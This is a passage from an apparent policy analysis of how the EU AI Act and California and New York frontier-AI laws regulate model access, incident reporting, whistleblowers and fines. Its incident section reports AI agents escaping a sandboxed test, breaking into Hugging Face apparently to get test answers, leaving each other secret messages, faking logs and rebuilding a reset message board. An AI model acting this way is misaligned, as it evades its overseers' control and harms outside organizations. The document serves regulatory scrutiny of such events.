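Article 92 lets the office examine the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. The second ground applies in particular after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The office may appoint panel members to examine the model. Before it requests access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. This is a formal step under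 the article, separate from the technical compliance dialogues.

The office can request access through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Evaluators could use it to give the model tasks, such as finding a weakness in a computer network, and record how well it does. The office can also request source code, which might show how the company trained the model and which filters surround it. Evaluators need the model's weights for some studies of how it reaches its answers, but a developer might contest whether the article's reference to other "technical means" covers weights.

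It is also uncertain how early the office can use Article 92. If the office asked to test an unfinished model, the company could resist by citing the AI Act's exclusion for models still in development, and the office could cite the Commission's broader view of a model's lifecycle. The office's case would be stronger for a finished model with a planned European launch date than for one halfway through training.

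If the Commission requests access to evaluate a model, the provider must comply or risk a fine, but it can release the model while the evaluation continues. To keep the model off the market, the Commission would have to use its separate power to restrict or withdraw it.

Staffing may limit authorities more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. He cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. His precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. A developer might replace a frontier model in that time.

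One partial remedy, suggested by Christoph, is for the office to send Article 91 requests early and routinely to every signatory of the Code of Practice. If it waited until something looked wrong, it would start reading when the launch was already close. Routine requests would take more staff time, but they would give the office a basis for comparison when a company announced a new model.

### Launch day

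The transparency reports for California and New York are due by launch. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output (such as text or images), intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework.

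The company can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. It posts the report on its own website and doesn't have to send it to Cal OES or DFS first. Officials therefore see it when the public does, and no provision delays the launch while they review it. Neither state has a right to test the model beforehand, but the federal government has a separate 30-day early-access scheme.

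The European counterpart is the model report, a much fuller document that signatories to the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office. In it, the company describes the model and how it behaves, explains why it considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable, and documents the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgment. The company also states the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, which a regulator might later find the most useful part.

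A company must submit its model report by the time it places the model on the market, but it doesn't need the AI Office to accept the report before release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may first send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the office sees the full report.

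A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, doesn't have to give the office a model report in this form. The office can demand the underlying documents under Article 91, and Christoph notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more of these requests than signatories get.

### California's outside checkers

Cal OES cannot test models itself, so California is trying to build a supply of private experts who can. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026.

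SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of an AI model. The state's Government Operations Agency, which runs the scheme, must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency considers whether an organization has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay the organization at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures to suspend or remove an organization that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest.

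Developers do not have to hire an auditor. The statute expressly provides that it does not make this a condition of developing or deploying a model, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's announcement of his own bill, calls the framework voluntary. One reason to take part is that if someone sues a company over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

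The state would learn little about individual models even if every developer volunteered. Each organization reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, and the first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation. The law doesn't require the organizations to report what they find in particular models.

The other law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work for the company, and the people doing the audit may not negotiate for a job there during the audit. Anyone who worked on the audited subject at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

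The auditor gives its report to the audited company, not to the state. In the report, the auditor must list deficiencies, explain whether the company follows its own safety protocols, and identify anything it could not examine. The auditor keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a prosecutor might be able to obtain them in a later case. The agency can obtain information when it investigates an auditor for misconduct, but that investigation would be about whether the auditor did the job properly.

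These laws could matter more if California made outside testing compulsory. The governor ordered agencies to fast-track both, and on 18 November his administration recommended requiring independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Neither law currently lets the state see a model earlier or makes a developer wait for an assessment.

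### One model, from approval to launch

Suppose a large frontier developer approves the same 1.2 × 10^26-operation run on 1 March 2027. It has signed the Code of Practice, filed its New York disclosure statement, and plans to sell the model in Europe and the United States. It sends internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. It finishes assessing the new model's internal risks on 2 July, too late for the June summary, and no critical safety incident occurs.

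| Date in 2027 | What the company does | What California and New York learn | What the European Commission learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Approves the training run | Nothing about the run | Nothing yet |
| 15 March | Reaches the deadline for its Article 52 notice | Nothing | A model above the threshold is coming |
| 1 April | Starts training | Nothing | Whatever it asks about in a dialogue or document request |
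| 27 May | Finishes the main run | Nothing | The same |
| 30 June | Sends its quarterly summary | Risks from internal use of older models | Nothing from the summary |
| 5 July | Begins using the new model extensively inside the company | Nothing | Test results, if it requests them |
| 20 September | Launches the model | The contents of the public transparency report | The same public report, and an interim model report |
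| 30 September | Sends its next quarterly summary | Risks from internal use that began 12 weeks earlier | Nothing from the summary |
| 11 October | Reaches the extended deadline for its full model report | Nothing more | The complete model report |

The Commission knows about this model 27 weeks before the company has to disclose it to either state. But for the first 16 of those weeks, the company has no finished model in regular use. To test one before launch, the AI Office would have 11 weeks from 5 July to obtain documents, find them insufficient, appoint experts, get access and run the tests. The company could still launch on 20 September if that work was unfinished.

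## Incident reports and whistleblower protection

Companies largely control when states receive their transparency reports and quarterly summaries. A report of a serious accident or a warning from an employee could reach an authority much earlier, in the middle of a training run or months before a launch. All the frontier AI laws therefore require developers to report certain incidents, and California's also protects some employees who raise concerns.

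### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
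- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, developers do not have to report most near misses. For example, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone was hurt. Only the deception category covers events that harm nobody, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets all of that category's conditions.

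Events inside a lab count as incidents if they meet the definition. In California and New York, a report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a "serious incident" as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. This definition still requires harm to occur, but the Code of Practice also sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, so a signatory would have to report the theft that California's definition leaves out.

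### How fast, and to whom

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The section of the law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, does not require that warning to go to Cal OES.

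*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York's amended act has a 72-hour reporting deadline. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that spent a month deciding whether its model had been deceptive would then have three more days to report it, so the shorter deadline may save less time than it appears to. An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, adds that New York has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

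The AI Act only requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay". Signatories to the Code of Practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

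The European report is also much more useful to a regulator because it covers the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the company's corrective measures. In California and New York, the developer must report the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

Cal OES or the Attorney General must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before forwarding a report to other parts of government. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request and sees only an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

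Neither Cal OES nor New York's DFS can order a developer to do anything in response to an incident report. The Attorney General of either state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report, but the incident rules require only that developers report on time.

The states may eventually stop receiving some reports. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to California, and a developer could then comply with the federal rule instead. DFS will have a similar power, as Davis Polk notes.

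### The July attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, with the usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

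Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. The office also notes OpenAI's claim that the company learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face informed it.

OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules were not yet in force. In California, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported.

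Nobody was hurt, so the answer depends on the deception category. KQED described the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and, as far as anyone knows, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

In July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that partly answered this question. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

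The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet because the losses were small and far from mass injury. But the statute includes evading human control among its catastrophic risks, and hundreds of agents working together to evade their developer's controls is fairly direct evidence of that risk. Cal OES's answer was defensible on 10 August, but it is harder to defend now.

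OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, according to a conference talk by its staff that Küsters summarizes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. After an unrelated outage, OpenAI found the agents' message board, reset it and closed the flaws behind it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. A law that covered near misses could have required OpenAI to report the first discovery, although a 15-day deadline might not have expired until after the attack.

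Arnold and Llerena argue that the current definition is circular because a company has to report an event only if it already knows that the event involved deception and increased risk, which is what a report is meant to find out. They would require companies to report unexpected behavior and security failures even if they cause no harm. In response to criticism of the law, a Cal OES spokesperson said it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit would be reasonable if California required a long investigation report, but it requires little more than a date and a paragraph. After the attack, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

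### The incidents that followed

Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

Outside researchers exposed two more cases at OpenAI. The company's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts, and had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit security flaws. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI had notified 100 third parties of misaligned activity by its models by 30 September. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during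 testing.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on RubyGems with the AI Office. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. The date matters because the act requires reports without undue delay, and the wiki incident began in the spring.

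Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report any of this in Europe, given the AI Act's exemption for models still in development. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the affected model was unreleased. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

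The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing (MLex, 2026), but the act doesn't address a model that escapes from a closed test. In the July case, the AI Office can also argue that at least one model involved may already have been on the market, because it was a version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI previewed in June and released in July.

The AI Office acted before the legal question was settled. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

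| Authority | Response to the July attack | Time since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Told legislators that SB 53 did not require a report | 20 days |
| California Attorney General | Served a subpoena | About 10 weeks |
| European AI Office | Had sent information requests, as the Commission disclosed on 14 October | 12 weeks at most |
| California Attorney General | Sued, seeking an injunction and penalties | More than 14 weeks |

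None of these steps had stopped a model by the time the Attorney General sued. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with mostly public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, even an authority with subpoena power had trouble learning what had happened, which makes employees who already know especially valuable to regulators as sources.

### Which employees the law protects

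SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for weapons knowledge clearly qualifies. An engineer on the training team who notices that a model has such knowledge might not, and an outside contractor probably doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

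SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe, but not proof, that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to journalists, outside evaluators or Cal OES, although Cal OES runs a portal where any member of the public can report an incident. California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported a legal violation to any government agency, but a company may develop a dangerous model without breaking any law.

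A large developer must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. Directors who receive a disclosure before a launch can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

An employee who sues over retaliation can ask for a temporary order, which protects the employee while the case continues but does not delay the model's training or release. The employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

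The EU protects more people, because the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act, and the directive covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They may report directly to an authority, and the AI Office has had a secure channel for them since November 2025. They may also go public if authorities fail to act in time or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Once a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds.

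However, the directive protects reports of legal breaches, and it works through member states' laws. A safety researcher employed in San Francisco could send documents to Brussels but might be unable to sue in a European court if the company fired them.

The final text of New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law provides some protection. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a public body about a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In some respects this is broader than SB 53, because it isn't limited to people with safety jobs. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer first, with exceptions that include imminent danger.

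### The employees who spoke out in 2026

By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators, Duball reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. One of them said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

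If the information went only to outside evaluators, SB 53's protection against retaliation would probably not apply, however serious the information was. This is a weakness because evaluators can often understand a technical warning better than a prosecutor can. OpenAI had also limited what METR and Redwood could examine. Mission Local reported that the two groups looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

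Other employees spoke publicly. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned over the technology's risks. SB 53 does not protect public statements like these, but authorities can still use them. The Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

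### A warning before a launch

An insider could alert an authority before a model launches. In the earlier example of a model launched on 20 September 2027, the company finishes assessing its internal risks on 2 July. A safety researcher who disagreed with the assessment could write to the California Attorney General that day, 80 days before the launch and about three months before Cal OES would receive the next quarterly summary.

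The Attorney General could question the company, issue a subpoena, alert the federal government or prepare a lawsuit. At the pace of the OpenAI case, the subpoena would go out about ten days before the launch and the lawsuit would come several weeks after it. An insider who supplied the test results could shorten this timeline considerably, since the state spent much of that case trying to get information from the company. But a lawsuit to block the release would still have to rely on a law other than SB 53.

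The same warning would be more useful in the EU, where it could help the AI Office justify running its own tests on the model or, if the evidence was strong enough, keeping it off the European market.

Even in California, a call from the Attorney General's office could change a company's decision to launch a model. The company's lawyers would know that the state had the researcher's account, so publishing a reassuring transparency report would be riskier. If the report left out the danger the state had asked about, the company would have trouble defending the omission as an honest mistake.

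## Fines measured against the value of a release

California could fine a large developer up to $1 million for publishing a misleading transparency report or failing to follow its own safety framework. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine is far larger, but the company could still lose more by delaying an important model.

### Who can impose a fine, and for what

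Under SB 53, the Attorney General has to sue to obtain a penalty, and its size depends on the severity of the violation. The text archived by AGORA lists four breaches that can lead to a penalty: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the company meant to break the law, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. An earlier version of the bill capped the penalty at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

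New York's Attorney General will be able to sue over the same four breaches. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty clause of the amended RAISE Act, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version Governor Hochul first signed, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), set the caps at $10 million and $30 million. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million.

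Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), the only penalty DFS can impose itself is $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement or uncorrected false information. It must first give notice and hold a hearing. A company that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

In the EU, the Commission imposes the fine without going to court first. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that took proper care has a defense that is not in SB 53's penalty clause. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the act's substantive rules, refusing to provide information or falsifying it, denying access to a model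 for evaluation, or ignoring an order under Article 93, such as an order to withdraw a model.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. It then weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for a refusal as for a serious breach. A lower maximum would reward concealment, because a company facing a 3% fine for a serious breach could withhold the evidence and risk only 1%.

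SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover a refusal to answer the Attorney General's questions. If a company withholds documents, the state can ask a court to enforce its subpoena, but that takes time, and SB 53 adds no fine for the delay.

### The fines in hours of sales

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.14 million an hour. The table shows how long such a company would take to earn each maximum fine.

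| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 53 minutes |
| RAISE, first violation | $1 million | 53 minutes |
| RAISE, subsequent violation | $3 million | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| RAISE as first signed, subsequent violation | $30 million | 26 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | 11 days |

New York's lawmakers cut the fines substantially, but even the original amounts would have done little to deter a company of this size. A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. The EU sets higher maximums for breaches of its online platform law (6%) and its data protection law (4%).

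For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million floor matters more than the percentage, because 3% of their turnover is less than €15 million. The smaller the company, the larger the possible fine relative to its sales, and a lab with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30% of a year's revenue. The venture-funded lab in the earlier example, which had almost no sales, would face the full €15 million in Europe and no civil penalty under either state's frontier AI law.

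Because the maximum fine is a percentage of the preceding year's turnover, it also lags behind current sales when a company grows quickly. If turnover was $10 billion in the preceding year and is $30 billion this year, the maximum is $300 million, less than four days of current sales. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the breach or the one before the Commission's decision. If it is the latter, a long investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum.

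### How many violations?

The state maximums apply to each violation, and neither penalty clause specifies how to count violations. A client note from the law firm Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act*, gives three examples: failing to publish or update a framework, omitting a required disclosure and failing to report an incident. A prosecutor could charge several of these over a single model.

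Suppose a company releases a model that its framework required it to hold back. It leaves the worst test results out of its transparency report, tells the public that it followed the framework, and omits the same results from its next summary of internal risks. The California Attorney General could count four violations and ask for $4 million. In New York, the fines could total $10 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the others. The company would reply that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a penalty for an earlier one, which would limit New York's total to $4 million. Even if prosecutors got the count they prefer, the fines would total $14 million across both states, or about 12 hours of sales.

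A more ambitious prosecutor could argue that the company breaks its framework again each day the model stays available. Ninety days would then cost the company up to $90 million in California. The California statute neither rules out this argument nor clearly supports it, and no court has decided the question. The argument is weaker in New York, where the legislature wrote a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements but not for broken frameworks.

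### When a fine deters

Fines work best when obeying the law is cheap. A company that has already tested its model can summarize the results for far less than $1 million, so even a modest chance of a fine is a good reason to publish them. But keeping a promise not to release the model may cost hundreds of times as much.

Suppose a new model would raise the $10 billion company's sales by 20%, or $2 billion a year, and half of that would remain after the cost of running the model. A three-month delay would then cost $250 million in profit. This is a rough figure. The company might recover some of those sales later, or lose customers permanently to a rival that launched first. If it cared only about money, it would delay when

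p × F > D

where p is the probability that it ends up paying a fine, F is the size of the fine and D is the cost of the delay.

In California, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.4% of the cost of the delay, so it wouldn't deter the launch even if the company were certain to pay. The Attorney General would have to prove 250 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, to match what the company gained by launching.

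The EU's maximum fine of $300 million is only $50 million more than the delay would cost. For the expected fine to match the $250 million cost of the delay, the company would have to expect at least an 83% chance of paying the maximum (250 ÷ 300). A fine of half the maximum would be less than the cost of the delay even if the company were certain to pay it. More generally, a single fine capped at 3% of annual revenue cannot outweigh a delay that costs more than 3% of annual revenue.

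But the company can avoid the European fine by delaying only in Europe. If a quarter of the extra sales would come from Europe, a three-month delay there costs $62.5 million, and a 21% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make that delay worthwhile. The EU fine is therefore much more likely to keep a model out of Europe for a few months than to delay its release elsewhere.

The probability p depends on whether an authority learns of the breach, decides to bring a case and wins it. If a breach has an even chance of coming to light, and the authority then has an even chance of both bringing a case and winning it, p is 25%. In the example, that would be just enough to justify a European delay at the maximum fine (25% of $300 million is $75 million), but not at half the maximum.

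Some breaches are much easier to find than others. Anyone can check a company's website for a missing transparency report, but perhaps only a dozen employees know that a model crossed an internal threshold. Even the company may not notice a problem. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

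Timing also weakens the fine. The company earns money from the new model as soon as it goes on sale, but pays the fine only after an investigation, a hearing and perhaps an appeal. By then a newer model may have replaced the one in the case.

### Costs beyond the fine

The comparison so far leaves out reputation. Steptoe warns that companies that violate the rules may lose goodwill among people who use AI. This could easily be a larger loss than the fine. If an official finding drove away customers who accounted for 1% of the company's revenue, the company would lose $100 million in sales over a year, a hundred times California's maximum fine. But customers have to hear about the violation and care enough to switch, and they may care much more about a model leaking their data than about a company skipping a test for biological weapons. Companies can also get bad publicity without a fine,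 as OpenAI did in 2026, so an official penalty mainly makes the accusation harder to dismiss.

A judge would probably see repeated violations as more severe and set each penalty closer to the maximum, which New York triples for repeated violations. A company with several findings against it would also have trouble persuading anyone that its latest misstatement was an honest mistake. Still, the extra fines would be small. If each of the three model releases in the Midas Project's second complaint against OpenAI involved one breach of the framework and one deficient transparency report, the maximum total fine in California would be $6 million.

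Private lawsuits could cost a developer far more than the fines. The National Law Review notes that California's SB 53 doesn't let members of the public sue over a violation, and the New York State Senate's text of that state's act doesn't either. But SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. A hospital that lost its records in an AI-driven cyberattack might sue the developer for negligence, and use the framework the developer failed to follow as evidence that it knew which precautions it should have taken. The developer could blame someone else, such as the hacker who misused the model, and New York's act expressly preserves that argument.

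Such a lawsuit also requires a plaintiff who has suffered harm, so a company that releases a dangerous model pays no damages if no one is harmed. In a disaster, the damage may exceed everything the company owns, and its shareholders will not owe the rest. The threat of damages is therefore weakest for the rare and enormous harms that led legislators to write these laws.

The EU has a better option, which is to fine a company for ignoring an order. By the time the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, it knows about the model and has gathered evidence against it, so a fine for refusing is likely. The Commission also calculates the maximum fine from worldwide turnover, while the order affects only European sales. In the example, selling the new model in Europe for a year would bring in $250 million in profit, and the maximum fine is $300 million. A company fined that much would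 lose money by refusing to comply for a year, even before legal costs.

If the company kept refusing, the Commission could try to fine it again. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which usually means a charge that grows until a company complies, but it sets no amount and does not list the payment among the Commission's powers. Without such a charge, each further fine would probably need a new decision, with new preliminary findings and another chance for the company to respond.

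### The record up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York could not have imposed one because the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

California has had the power to impose fines under SB 53 since January, but the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under older laws. Any penalty it wins will not be an SB 53 fine, so that law's $1 million maximum will not limit it.

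According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission gained its power to fine providers. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their safety duties. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had not settled whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

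Giving a misleading answer to a formal request is a separate breach, so the Commission may be able to fine a company for that alone. But until one of these authorities imposes a fine, companies have to guess how likely a penalty is and how close it would come to the maximum.

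## The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to keep a model off the European market. It leaves several important points unclear, including whether the power covers a model that nobody in Europe can use yet.

### The three clauses

The text of the European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate".

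Clause (a) covers compliance with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Clause (b) covers measures to mitigate risk, such as stronger filters or tighter security around the weights. The Commission can request them only if its evaluation of the model under Article 92 raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level.

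Under clause (c), the Commission may ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction could limit the model to vetted customers. The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. By analogy, a company would withdraw a model by no longer supplying it, and recall it by also disabling the copies customers already have.

Clause (a) doesn't cover Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If a company never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission couldn't use clause (a) to make it check. The Commission would have to evaluate the model itself and then, if the results were alarming, request mitigation under clause (b).

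The legislature may have wanted the Commission to examine a model before telling its maker how to make it safer, or the omission may be an accident of drafting. Either way, the omission delays the Commission more than it reduces its authority, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 and can mention the possible fine when asking the company to comply voluntarily.

Clause (c) has no condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a withdrawal without first evaluating the model or finding that the company broke a rule. Clause (b) supports this reading, because the drafters required an evaluation there but not in clause (c).

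A company would object that the Commission would then need more evidence to ask for a better filter than to remove the whole product from 27 countries. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as escalating from requests for documents to evaluations to measures. Recital 164, in the act's explanatory preamble, refers to the AI Office investigating "possible infringements" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, so a court would consider whether a milder one would have worked.

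The literal reading is probably right about procedure, but the company has a point about evidence. If a company's own tests showed that its model gave expert help with a pathogen, a judge would be unlikely to annul a withdrawal merely because the Commission had not repeated them, but would probably annul one based on press reports.

### Whether a request binds the company

The first paragraph of Article 93 uses the mild word "request" for the power to remove a model from the market, and it doesn't mention a decision. The third paragraph, by contrast, lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding "by decision", and under the EU treaties a decision binds its addressee. A company could therefore argue that it may decline a request if it accepts the risk of a fine.

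The stronger argument is that a request is binding. In the European Commission's text, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", which would be unusual if compliance were voluntary. The act also uses "request" for access to a model under Article 92, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the Commission's procedural rules, treats such a request as a formal decision with a deadline.

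The Commission would be wise to put an Article 93 request in the same form, because it has been gentler with requests for information. Mätzler notes that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores one gets a second request before it risks a fine.

A fine is the only sanction for refusing a request under Article 93, whether or not the request is binding. The Commission can't switch off a company's servers, and Article 93 doesn't let it ask a court to do so. Whether the request is binding matters more for when the company can sue. EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, so a company that received a nonbinding request might have to refuse it, wait for the fine and then challenge the fine.

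### Dialogue, commitments and hearings

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company, as it may under Article 92. The dialogue has no time limit.

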